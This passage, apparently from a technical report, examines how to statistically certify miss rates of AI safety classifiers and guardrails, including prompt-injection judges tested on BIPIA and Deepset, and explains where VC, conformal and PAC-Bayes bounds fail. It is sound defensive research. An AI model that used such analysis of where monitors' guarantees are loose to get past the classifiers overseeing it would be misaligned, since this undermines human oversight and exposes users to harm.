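For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 299 harmful examples, since 0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495. With only 298, a classifier that misses exactly 1% of harmful inputs would catch every example slightly more than 5% of the time. Raising the confidence to 99.9% at ε = 1% takes 688 examples, and lowering ε to 0.1% at δ = 5% takes 2,995. The linear probe needs the same 299 examples as the language-model classifier, although its VC bound for a perfect fit requires 11.4 million.

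Good classifiers often fail the zero-miss test. One with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of catching all 299 examples, and one with a rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance. A larger test that allows some misses gives them a better chance of passing.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general version in 1934. After k misses in n examples, their upper bound is the largest rate r at which a result of k or fewer misses still has probability at least δ. When k is less than n, it solves

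C(n, 0)(1 − r)^n + C(n, 1)·r(1 − r)^(n−1) + … + C(n, k)·r^k(1 − r)^(n−k) = δ.

With k = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the zero-miss rule. With 5 misses in 1,000 examples, the observed rate is 0.5% and the bound is about 1.05%, so the classifier narrowly fails to get a 1% certificate.

| Misses observed | Harmful examples needed to certify a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
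| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 1,693 |

The developer has to fix the number of examples in advance, because adding examples until the bound drops below 1% gives the classifier many chances to pass, and the 5% limit covers only one. With 10,000 examples, the rule allows about 83 misses. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5% would miss about 50 and almost always pass. With the usability test's 100,000 harmful examples, a classifier could miss 940 and still pass.

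Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) recommends this exact calculation over two common shortcuts. One is the Hoeffding-type formula k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is valid but gives 4.4% for 5 misses in 1,000. The other treats the observed error rate as normally distributed and adds two standard deviations. If the test finds no errors, the resulting interval has zero width, as if the classifier were perfect. For each monitor that flagged none of Reflection AI's 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the exact bound puts the false alarm rate below 0.093% with 95% confidence, if the sessions were independent.

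Langford calls the exact bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because, when the classifier's error rate is large enough, the bound fails on a fraction δ of samples. The only assumption a developer cannot check is that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution encountered in deployment.

### Held-out bounds against training-set bounds

A bound computed from the training data would allow every example to be used for training. Langford compared this approach with held-out bounds on small public data sets. In one comparison, the held-out bound came from training decision trees on 80% of the data and testing them on the other 20%. The training-set bound used all the data for training and added a penalty for the choices the algorithm had made in building each tree. The training-set bound was better on some of the smaller data sets. A data set of 100 leaves only 20 held-out examples,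 and even a classifier that gets all 20 right can't be certified to have an error rate below 14%.

The other comparison used support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier in a transformed space, on eight problems with 145 to 1,428 examples. The bound computed from a held-out 30% of the data was tighter than a training-set bound that averages over many nearby classifiers, even when the training-set bound could use all the data. Safety classifiers usually have far more examples, which favours the held-out bound further.

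### Choosing among candidates

The coin-flip argument fails if the developer uses the held-out examples to pick the classifier. Suppose 20 candidates each miss slightly more than 1% of harmful inputs, and their misses are unrelated. The probability that at least one catches all 299 examples is about 64%. A developer who tests all 20 and certifies one that passes would therefore usually issue a false certificate.

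The simplest fix is to divide δ among the candidates, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction. With 20 candidates, each test may fail with probability 0.25%, and by the union bound the total failure probability stays at or below 5%. A candidate with no misses then needs 597 examples instead of 299. With 648 candidates, the number of configurations in Reflection AI's search, it needs 943. The stored-bits bound uses the same calculation but counts every network that fits in the memory, instead of only the finished candidates. The correction holds however the candidates' misses are correlated, as long as the developer fixed the list of candidates before using the held-out examples.

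*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a general procedure. For each candidate, the developer tests the hypothesis that its miss rate is above the target, and the candidate passes if its test result would be improbable enough under that hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that passes meets the target, so the developer may pick any of them, even by comparing their false alarms on the same data.

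Testing the candidates in a fixed order can remove the need to divide δ. The developer lists the candidates in advance, with the most cautious first, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. A false certificate can occur only if the first candidate on the list that violates the target passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. A candidate without misses therefore needs only 299 examples again. In experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, this method certified far more than the Bonferroni correction did. If the order is poor, however, an early failure can end the search before it reaches a good candidate.

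### Reusing held-out examples

Both repairs assume that the developer lists the candidates in advance. In practice, developers often look at a test result, change the classifier and test again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show the danger of this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them equally into training and held-out sets. Their simulated analyst kept 500 attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% accuracy on both sets, although no classifier can average more than 50% on new examples.

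One remedy is to limit how much the developer learns from each test. Suppose a developer builds 20 classifiers in turn and learns only whether each one passed with no misses. Each answer is pass or fail, so the developer could submit at most 2^20 − 1 different classifiers across all possible sequences of answers. Dividing δ among them raises the requirement to 1,678 examples, and every further round adds about 69. Dwork and colleagues use the same counting argument for their method SparseValidate. The developer must not see which examples the classifier missed, because that would reveal much more than one bit.

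Their better-known method, Thresholdout, reports error rates instead of verdicts. It compares the error rates on the training and held-out sets. If the two are close, it returns the training rate, so the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out rate with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. In the random-data experiment, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. However, to report 20 rates to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 113 million held-out examples, even with the smallest budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in the proof for direct use, and their experiment used weaker settings.

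In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) found that such worst-case guarantees often require more data than using fresh examples for every test. In their alternative, Guess-and-Check, the developer guesses an error rate and a margin from other data, and the procedure checks the guess against the held-out set. A correct guess reveals almost nothing about the held-out set and has little effect on later margins. After a wrong guess, the procedure returns a rounded held-out rate and widens later margins. The guarantee holds however the developer arrives at the guesses, and in the paper's experiments it improved on the worst-case bounds by orders of magnitude.

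### Tuning one threshold

Many developers train a score first and choose the decision threshold afterwards. If the score is fixed, the possible classifiers differ only in the threshold, so their class has VC dimension 1. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, the probability that the observed and true miss rates differ by more than ε at any threshold is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 harmful examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about ±1.4 percentage points for all thresholds at once, the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single threshold chosen in advance. The general Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality would give ±10.7 points.

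A margin of 1.4 points is too wide to certify a miss rate below 1%, but a more direct argument avoids it. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among 299 harmful examples, so that the classifier catches all of them. Let τ₀ be the threshold at which the true miss rate is exactly 1%. The chosen threshold is too high only if none of the 299 examples scored below τ₀, which has probability 0.99^299, or less than 5%. Tuning the threshold therefore requires no more examples than testing a fixed classifier. With 1,049 examples, the developer can set the threshold so that the classifier misses exactly five, with the same guarantee. The certificate does not limit false alarms, which may be frequent if a few harmful examples have very low scores.

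The argument depends on a single ordering from strict to lenient, but HaloGuard's rule combines two thresholds, and pairs of thresholds have no such ordering. A developer could instead test a 20-by-20 grid of pairs with the Bonferroni correction, which requires 895 examples to certify a pair that misses none of them.

### Certified guardrail prompts

Some hosted language models return a verdict but no score, so a developer who uses one as a safety classifier can't tune a threshold but can still change the model's instructions. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, search for instructions that keep the miss rate below a target with 90% confidence while minimizing false alarms.

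CPS generates 20 prompts from training data, then tests them all on held-out examples using the Clopper–Pearson bound with the Bonferroni correction. CRISP rewrites prompts over 20 rounds in response to earlier certificates and uses Guess-and-Check to keep the certificates valid while reusing the held-out examples. The table compares the two methods on fresh test data from BIPIA, a set of documents containing instructions hidden by attackers.

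| Model and target miss rate | CPS: misses / false alarms | CRISP: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 6% / 16% | 2% / 42% |
| GPT-4o mini, 20% | 12% / 14% | 11% / 14% |
| GPT-4o mini, 30% | 25% / 12% | 20% / 14% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 10% | no certificate | 1% / 22% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 20% | no certificate | 14% / 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 30% | 17% / 14% | 18% / 11% |

Jawad and colleagues ran the same six settings on Deepset, a smaller collection of direct attacks. Across all twelve settings, CRISP always found a prompt it could certify, while CPS failed in four. They also tested two tasks in which the model checks answers, one for leaked system prompts and one for disclosed personal data. The target was 30%, and miss rates were between 8% and 22%. Every certified prompt met its target on the test data.

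A single test split can show only whether one certificate held, so Jawad and colleagues redrew the BIPIA split 50 times and ran CRISP on each. With a target of 20%, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts met the target on test data, with an average miss rate of 9%. With a target of 30%, it certified a prompt in all 50 splits, and all 50 met the target, with an average miss rate of 15%. CRISP was conservative here, since its guarantee allows a failure rate of up to 10%. However, the splits overlap, so they are weaker evidence than 50 separate data sets would be.

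The certification sets contained 903 harmful examples for BIPIA, 149 for Deepset, 140 for leaked prompts and 889 for personal data. Small samples explain some of the difficulty of certification. To certify a miss rate below 10% on Deepset, CPS could accept at most 5 misses in 149, an observed rate of 3.4%. The BIPIA sample was large enough to certify a miss rate below 1% if a prompt missed at most one example. The prompts missed far more, so a larger sample alone would not have been enough to certify them below 1%.

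Prompt length did not affect these numbers, because CPS tests finished prompts instead of counting every possible wording. The certificates do not cover attackers who change their methods after deployment.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control methods tune a setting, usually a threshold, on held-out examples so that an error rate stays below a target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that these methods start with a trained model and that the guarantee holds whatever the model's quality. Some versions control the error rate only on average over the calibration samples, which is weaker than an error certificate. The studies below use the stronger, high-probability form.

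In *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), a guardrail model checks each claim as a language model writes it, and the system goes back and rewrites claims that look unsafe. Held-out prompts then give an upper bound on the average risk of the output. On two collections of harmful requests, all the tested settings stayed below the target risk of 0.10. The method took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 with caching, compared with more than 40 seconds for generating ten answers and picking the safest.

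Kang and colleagues, however, certify risk, which they define as the probability of harm that a guardrail model assigns to an answer. This differs from a miss rate because a harmful answer that the guardrail rates as safe adds almost nothing to the measured risk. A guardrail that rated everything as safe would produce the best possible certificate. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends heavily on the quality of the guardrail. Certifying the guardrail's misses would require labels from another source.

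A good bound also cannot make up for a classifier that errs too often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies systems that may abstain when their score is low. Let μ be the error rate without abstention, α the target, and p the share of inputs that the system answers. The answered inputs contribute at most αp to μ, and the rest contribute at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and the system must abstain on at least

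(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all inputs. Reflection AI's probe, with its miss rate of 6.9%, would have to pass about 6% of harmful chunks or more to another check to get below 1% on the rest, however many examples the developer had.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target, using six open models with 3 to 72 billion weights. The tasks were information extraction, question answering and classification, and none involved safety filters. For targets between 5% and 20%, a Hoeffding bound certified 51 combinations, a bound that uses the variance certified 72, and a sequential betting method certified 80. None of the certified systems exceeded its target in the main test. On one extraction task, the models' average error rate was 3.3%, and certification required no abstention. On a question-answering set with an average error rate of 80%, no method certified any combination.

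The choice of bound matters less for miss rates, because Clopper–Pearson uses the exact distribution of yes-or-no errors. Changing the data set matters much more. When Kotte calibrated a system on one data set and used it on another, 14 of 16 transfers exceeded the target.

### What held-out certificates cost

Examples set aside for a certificate cannot also train the classifier. For a developer with 100,000 harmful examples, reserving 1,049 uses about 1% of the supply. The share is much larger when examples are scarce. For leaked system prompts, Jawad and colleagues had 245 harmful examples after filtering and used 140 for certification, leaving 53 for training and 52 for the final test. Langford notes that for some learning problems, training on the withheld examples could have turned a classifier no better than chance into a perfect one.

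A certificate also applies to only one version of the classifier. Retraining changes the weights and therefore the unknown miss rate, so the new version needs its own test. If a developer retrains every month and wants 95% confidence that all twelve certificates in a year are valid, each version must catch all 546 harmful examples in its test. Using new examples for each test requires 6,552 a year.

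Developers also have a strong reason to examine the attacks that a classifier missed and add them to the training data. Doing so may improve the next version, but developers can no longer use those examples to certify it.

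## How loose the VC certificates are, and where the looseness comes from

A held-out test can certify a 1% miss rate for the tanh probe with 299 harmful examples. The published VC bound for sigmoid and tanh networks requires 2.4 × 10^18, about 8 quadrillion times as many. Better mathematics can remove part of this factor. The rest arises because the bound must hold for every network in the class at once.

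### The certificates side by side

The table gives the number of harmful examples each method needs to certify a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, assuming the classifier catches all of them.

| Method | Linear probe | Tanh probe | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 formula, VC bound for real-valued weights | 3.4 × 10^7 | 2.4 × 10^18 | about 6 × 10^41 |
| 1989 formula, stored-bits limit on the VC dimension where that is smaller | 3.4 × 10^7 | 3.5 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
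| Direct count of the stored networks | 4.5 × 10^6 | 2.9 × 10^8 | 8.9 × 10^12 |
| Held-out test of one finished network | 299 | 299 | 299 |

The first entry for the language-model classifier uses only the main term of the bound for softmax transformers, with inputs of 1,000 tokens. Only the last row meets the usability test's limit of 100,000 examples.

For the tanh probe, the total factor splits into four steps.

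| Change of method | Examples after the change | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the VC dimension by the 4.2 million stored bits | 3.5 × 10^10 | 69 million |
| Solve the VC inequality numerically | 1.2 × 10^10 | 3 |
| Count the stored networks directly | 2.9 × 10^8 | 40 |
| Test one finished network on held-out examples | 299 | 970,000 |

Replacing the VC bound for real-valued weights tightens the certificates most. That bound is so large because the proof of Khovanskii's theorem removes exponentials one at a time. The next two steps avoid a simplified formula, the ghost sample, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

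For a list of M networks and no observed misses, the required sample is ln(M/δ)/ε. At δ = 5%, the logarithm is 3.0 for one network and 2.9 million for all the networks that can be encoded in 4.2 million bits. The extra examples are needed because any of those networks can be chosen after seeing the sample, so the last step does not correct a loose proof.

The linear probe's VC dimension is known exactly, but its certificate still requires 113,000 times as many examples as a held-out test. Most of this gap comes from the last step, which contributes a factor of about 15,000.

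### Three meanings of "tight"

A bound can be tight in the sense that it is close to the true VC dimension of the class. The value for the linear probe, 4,097, is exact. For the tanh probe with real-valued weights, the proved lower limit is 262,144 and the published upper limit is 2.9 × 10^14. With 16-bit weights, the upper limit is at most about 16 times the true value. The gap between W² and W⁴ concerns only this kind of tightness.

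A bound can also be tight for the worst distribution, meaning that some distribution requires about that many examples. For a class that shatters 262,144 inputs, the lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues is about 820,000 labelled examples, and Devroye and Lugosi's improved constant raises it to 2.2 million.

Those results concern learning and total error. For a uniform certificate of the miss rate, a direct argument gives a higher minimum. Suppose the harmful inputs are the 262,144 points that the tanh probe shatters. One of them occurs 97.3% of the time, and the others share the remaining 2.7% equally. In a sample of 9.5 million, each rare input appears about once on average, so about 37% of the rare inputs, which make up slightly more than 1% of harmful traffic, never appear. Because the class shatters the points, some choice of weights flags every input in the sample and misses all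 the others, giving a network with no observed misses but a true miss rate above 1%.

A uniform bound that holds for every distribution has to cover this network, so no such bound can certify 1% error with 9.5 million examples. In general, such a bound needs at least about (d − 1)/(eε) harmful examples, which is 9.6 million for the tanh probe and 151,000 for the linear probe. For both probes, the direct count of stored networks needs about 30 times this minimum, so it is fairly tight for the worst distribution.

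Developers care most about whether a bound is tight for their classifier and data, meaning that the certified miss rate is close to the actual one. If a tanh probe misses 50 of 10,000 held-out harmful examples, the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies a miss rate of at most 0.63%, close to the observed 0.5%. The bound from directly counting stored networks is vacuous even with 100,000 examples and no misses.

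### Why a better VC bound would not be enough

Even if mathematicians closed the gap between W² and W⁴, the certificate for the tanh probe would still be unusable.

1. The tanh probe can shatter 262,144 inputs.
2. A uniform bound that holds for every distribution therefore needs at least 9.6 million harmful examples to certify a 1% miss rate.
3. Developers have about 100,000 harmful examples.

The likely improvements to the VC bounds would not change the best uniform certificate. Karpinski and Macintyre expected a bound of order Wk·log(Wk). With a constant factor of 1, that bound would be about 410 million for the tanh probe, roughly 100 times the stored-bits limit. A bound of W² would be 69 billion.

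The proof that the tanh probe shatters 262,144 inputs uses artificial activations that real text may never produce. If real activations have a simpler structure, the probe might shatter fewer of them, but nobody has proved a useful limit on how many. This objection applies less to the linear probe, which shatters any 4,097 activation vectors in general position, including real ones. The linear probe's minimum of 151,000 examples is already above 100,000.

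The minimum of 9.6 million examples applies because the bound must hold for every distribution and every network in the class. The argument for it uses a distribution made up largely of unrelated rare attacks and a network that has memorised its sample. Real attacks often come in families, and training may rarely find such a network. A method that uses either difference can need far fewer examples, but the VC dimension would no longer determine its sample size.

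The supply of examples could grow. Mistral reportedly trained Shieldstral on 54.1 million samples of all kinds, so a large developer might collect 10 million harmful ones. That would meet the theoretical minimum for the tanh probe, but the best proved uniform bound would still require 291 million. Relaxing the target to a 10% miss rate divides all these numbers by about ten, which lowers the requirement to 29 million examples for the tanh probe and 450,000 for the linear probe, both still above the limit.

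The usability test allows at most 100,000 examples. With that many, no uniform bound of this kind can pass the test for a class with a VC dimension above about 2,700. The VC inequality, solved numerically, passes only up to a dimension of 35.

### Networks that fit random labels

The worst-case network in the argument above has memorised its sample. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that ordinary training can find such networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and then trained the same networks with the same settings after replacing every label with a random one. The table shows runs without data augmentation or weight decay, two common ways to discourage memorisation.

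| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With random labels there is nothing to learn, so test accuracy stays near the 10% expected from guessing. Training still reached an almost perfect fit and took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. The networks also fitted images with shuffled pixels and images of random noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

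These results limit how tight a bound can be if it depends only on the network class and the number of examples. For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy is about 90 percentage points with random labels and 14 with true labels. Such a bound has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least about 90 points even for true labels.

Fitting one random labelling does not prove that a network can shatter its training set. If a network could fit at least half of all two-class labellings of 50,000 images, however, its VC dimension would be at least 25,000 by the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + r weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of r numbers each. For 100,000 inputs of 4,096 activations each, that network has 204,096 weights, which is fewer than the tanh probe has, but it is much wider.

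The experiments only partly support the idea that regularisation, which penalises or restricts complex solutions, makes the usable class smaller. The small AlexNet failed to fit random labels with weight decay turned on. But Inception on ImageNet still fitted 91.18% of them with both weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. With true labels, turning off all regularisation lowered ImageNet test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

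The evidence applies more directly to large safety classifiers than to small probes. The CIFAR10 networks had at least 24 weights per training image, and a fine-tuned language model with billions of weights usually has far more per example. Reflection AI's probe has about three labelled chunks for every weight, so it might be unable to fit random labels. A developer could check by running the same experiment on it.

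### Restricting the class to what training finds

After these experiments, many researchers tried to prove bounds for only the networks that training is likely to reach. They often replaced the number of weights with a measure of the weights' size, such as their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can grow with more training data even as test error falls. They trained a five-layer ReLU network with 1,024 units per layer on varying numbers of examples, m, from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, but two prominent bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68.

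The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values when the network had more examples to fit. The training runs used one example per step, and this growth was less of a problem with larger batches. VC bounds based on the number of weights shrink as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples, but they start from a much larger value.

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any choice of class could make the bound tight. They considered the smallest class that still covers the training algorithm, which contains only the classifiers the algorithm produces from typical samples. They constructed cases in which every classifier in this class has a tiny test error, but the uniform bound is still nearly vacuous.

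Their simplest case is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal its label and very many that contain only random noise. Training adds up the examples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, so the weights pick up the correct signal and a trace of each example's noise.

The calculation below uses their settings and 1,000 noise coordinates per training example. An answer is correct if its score multiplied by the true label is positive.

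- On a new input, the signal contributes 4 and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier is wrong less than once in 20,000 inputs.
- On a training example, the signal contributes 4 and the example's own noise contributes about 32, so the score is about 36.
- On a training example with its noise reversed, the score is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier is wrong.

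Reversing the noise in every training example produces a data set that the classifier gets entirely wrong. Random noise is as likely to point one way as the other, so this bad data set is as probable as the original one. A uniform bound may fail on a small fraction δ of all data sets, but these must be the same for every classifier, so the bound cannot exclude a different bad data set for each one. The bound on the difference between observed and true error must therefore be close to 100 percentage points.

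A similar effect appeared in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples m grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, test error fell roughly as 1/√m. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The trained network misclassified all of these new points, even though they follow the same distribution as the training data. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training examples.

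This result concerns two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the observed error may exceed the true error. In these examples, the classifier performs very badly on the bad data set but is in fact accurate, while a safety certificate needs to protect only against a classifier that looks more accurate than it is. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their proof does not cover purely one-sided bounds, but they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. Their proof also does not rule out uniform bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

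### Replies and later work

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that in such cases the trained classifier belongs to no class with a tight two-sided bound. They propose comparing it with a surrogate, a similar classifier that does belong to one. The average gap between the true and training errors of the trained classifier is the sum of three parts:

- the true error of the trained classifier minus that of the surrogate;
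- the true error of the surrogate minus its training error;
- the training error of the surrogate minus that of the trained classifier.

A uniform bound controls the middle part, and different arguments control the other two. In an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information about the training data gives a suitable surrogate. In an example from linear regression, the surrogate is the solution that training would have found from noiseless labels. Negrea and colleagues later corrected an error in the regression result by adopting stricter conditions from earlier work.

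This reply shows that uniform convergence can still help explain why a classifier works. It does not give a developer a certificate in the regression example, because computing the surrogate would require the noise-free labels.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considered a less fundamental explanation for why the bounds fail to shrink with more data. Networks might separate the classes by an unusual margin only near their training examples, which would distort margin-based bounds. The experiments gave no strong evidence for this, so the paper again attributed the problem to uniform convergence itself.

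By 2026, researchers had not agreed on a replacement. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that none of these experiments refutes the classical theorems. The theorems guarantee good performance on every distribution if the class is simple enough. Large networks do not meet that condition but may still perform well on particular distributions. Zhao likewise notes that a uniform bound can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly.

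According to many newer explanations, training is biased toward simple networks among those that fit the data, such as networks with small weights or smooth outputs. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity in a single network to low error on new data. For example, Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST perfectly with a kernel method that selects the solution with the smallest weights. Preprocessing the images increased the size of the weights from about 220 to 390 but lowered the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

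A certificate needs a proved guarantee, not just a plausible explanation of why trained networks do well. Label noise also limits how tight any two-sided bound can be. If 2% of labels are random mistakes, no classifier can have an error rate below 2% on new labels. A network that fits all its training labels then has a gap of at least two percentage points between its training error and its error on new labels, and Sterkenburg and colleagues note that more data cannot reduce this minimum.

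### Where uniform bounds are useful

A uniform bound remains valid even if the developer studies every miss, retrains on the same examples and keeps the best result. Those steps would invalidate a held-out bound.

At a 1% target, the pass-or-fail scheme for reusing held-out examples requires about 69 more examples for each additional round of testing, and the direct count of stored networks requires about 69 more for each additional bit. The uniform certificate for the tanh probe therefore requires about as many examples as 4.2 million rounds of testing, and the one for the linear probe about as many as 65,552 rounds. Few developers need that many rounds, but the uniform bound also lets them see exactly which examples the classifier missed.

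VC bounds are moderately loose for classes with few parameters. Control engineers use them with such classes to certify that a physical system, such as a robot, will stay within a safe set of states despite random disturbances. The certificate relies on a barrier function h, which is positive in a region inside the safe set. If h(next state) ≥ γ·h(current state) for a fixed γ between 0 and 1, a system that starts in this region is still there at the next step.

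Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, assume that engineers know how the system moves but have only samples of the disturbances. An optimiser chooses the coefficients of h so that the condition holds for every sampled disturbance. Because the optimiser uses the samples to choose h, a bound for a function fixed in advance does not apply. A VC bound does, and for any given state in the region it requires

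M ≥ (5/ε)·(ln(4/δ) + N·ln(40/ε))

samples, where N is the VC dimension. If h is a weighted sum of fixed functions, N is at most the number of coefficients. A polynomial of degree four in two variables has 15 coefficients, so at ε = 1% and δ = 5% the formula gives about 64,400 samples. This would meet the usability test's limit.

Even for this polynomial, the VC bound requires more samples than the scenario approach, which uses the convexity of the optimisation problem and needs only about 3,600. The scenario approach also gives guarantees over several steps, while the VC result covers one. The paper describes the VC sample size as potentially large and uses the scenario approach in its experiments.

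An earlier study, *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), proves one-step guarantees from observed transitions alone, for systems whose equations of motion are also unknown. Its certificates guarantee with 99.9999% confidence that, from at least 95% of the states in the safe set, the system stays safe at the next step with probability at least 95%. In the five examples where the simplest version succeeded, the scenario approach used 15,053 to 63,053 transitions. The VC formula would have required about 127,000 to 1.3 million, but it also covers barrier functions that are not linear in their coefficients, including some neural networks.

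A safety classifier can have similarly few adjustable numbers if it combines existing classifiers. Suppose a developer freezes ten classifiers, adds up their scores with adjustable weights, and flags an input when the total exceeds an adjustable threshold. The class of such combinations has 11 adjustable numbers and a VC dimension of at most 11. If the chosen combination catches every harmful example, certifying a 1% miss rate takes about 91,000 examples with the 1989 formula and about 12,500 with the direct count for 16-bit weights. The developer can use all of these examples to tune the weights, if none were used to train or choose the ten classifiers.

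## Tighter certificates computed from training data

A VC bound uses only a trained classifier's function class and the number of errors it made on the training sample. A developer can also measure how far the examples lie from the decision boundary, how much noise the weights tolerate, and how few bits can describe the change training made to the weights. Newer bounds replace the VC dimension with such quantities and, like VC bounds, let the developer train on every example.

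### Margins and weight sizes

The margin of an example is how far the network's output is from the decision threshold, on the correct side. *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998) showed that when margins are large, the size of a sigmoid network's weights can matter more than their number.

The proof replaces shattering with a stricter condition. A class γ-shatters a set of inputs if we can fix a reference level for each input so that, for every labelling of the set, some network in the class outputs at least γ above the level on inputs labelled harmful and at least γ below it on the others. The fat-shattering dimension fat(γ) is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters. It can be finite even when the VC dimension is infinite, because ordinary shattering also counts labellings that depend on tiny differences in output.

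Bartlett's shorter conference paper on the same results gives explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is at most the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or right by less than γ, plus

√((2/n)·(d·ln(50en/d)·log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ))), where d = fat(γ/16).

With 100,000 examples, this term exceeds 100% when d is above about 164. Even at d = 1, it is 9.4%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 15 million examples.

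Bartlett shows that fat(γ) is at most of order A²n₀/γ², ignoring logarithmic factors, for a network with one hidden layer, n₀ inputs and output weights whose absolute values sum to at most A. The outputs of tanh units lie between −1 and 1, so without a bias the margin cannot exceed A, and A²n₀/γ² is at least 4,096 for the tanh probe. If the hidden weights have the same limit A and the inputs lie between −B and B, the bound becomes B²A⁶·log n₀/γ⁴. This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, but doubling A multiplies it by 64. Bartlett does not specify the constant factors and reports no experiments, so these formulas alone give no numerical certificate.

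*Learning convex polytopes with margin* (Gottlieb, Kaufman and colleagues, 2018) uses a sharper bound for linear classifiers whose inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. If every point closer than γ to the boundary counts as an error, the VC dimension is at most (2/γ + 1)², regardless of the number of input features. At γ = 0.1 this is 441, compared with 4,097 for the linear probe without a margin. The number of harmful examples needed to certify a 1% miss rate falls from 11.4 million to 1.2 million. Passing the usability test would require a dimension of at most 35, so every harmful example would have to lie at least 0.41 from the boundary.

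Margin bounds have done poorly on trained deep networks. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) found that leading bounds based on weight sizes were vacuous for ReLU networks trained in the usual way on real data.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Dziugaite and Roy got a non-vacuous result from PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s. It certifies a randomised classifier, which draws its weights from a distribution Q each time it runs. The developer chooses Q after training but must fix another distribution P, the prior, before seeing the sample. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved from P, takes the place of the VC dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ,

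kl(observed error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ))/n,

where kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The certified error is the largest true error that satisfies the inequality.

Dziugaite and Roy trained a network in the ordinary way, added random noise to every weight, and then adjusted the weights and the noise to minimise the bound. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise adds little to the divergence, because its exact value carries little information. They trained one network, with 600 hidden units and about 471,000 weights, on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The noisy network had a test error of 3.4%, and the bound certified an error of at most 16.1%. The divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 0.016 bits per weight. When they trained the same architecture on random labels, the bound was vacuous.

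A safety classifier with the same divergence and no misses on 100,000 harmful examples would get a certificate of about 5%. That is five times the usability limit, but far better than the vacuous VC bound for a tanh probe of similar size.

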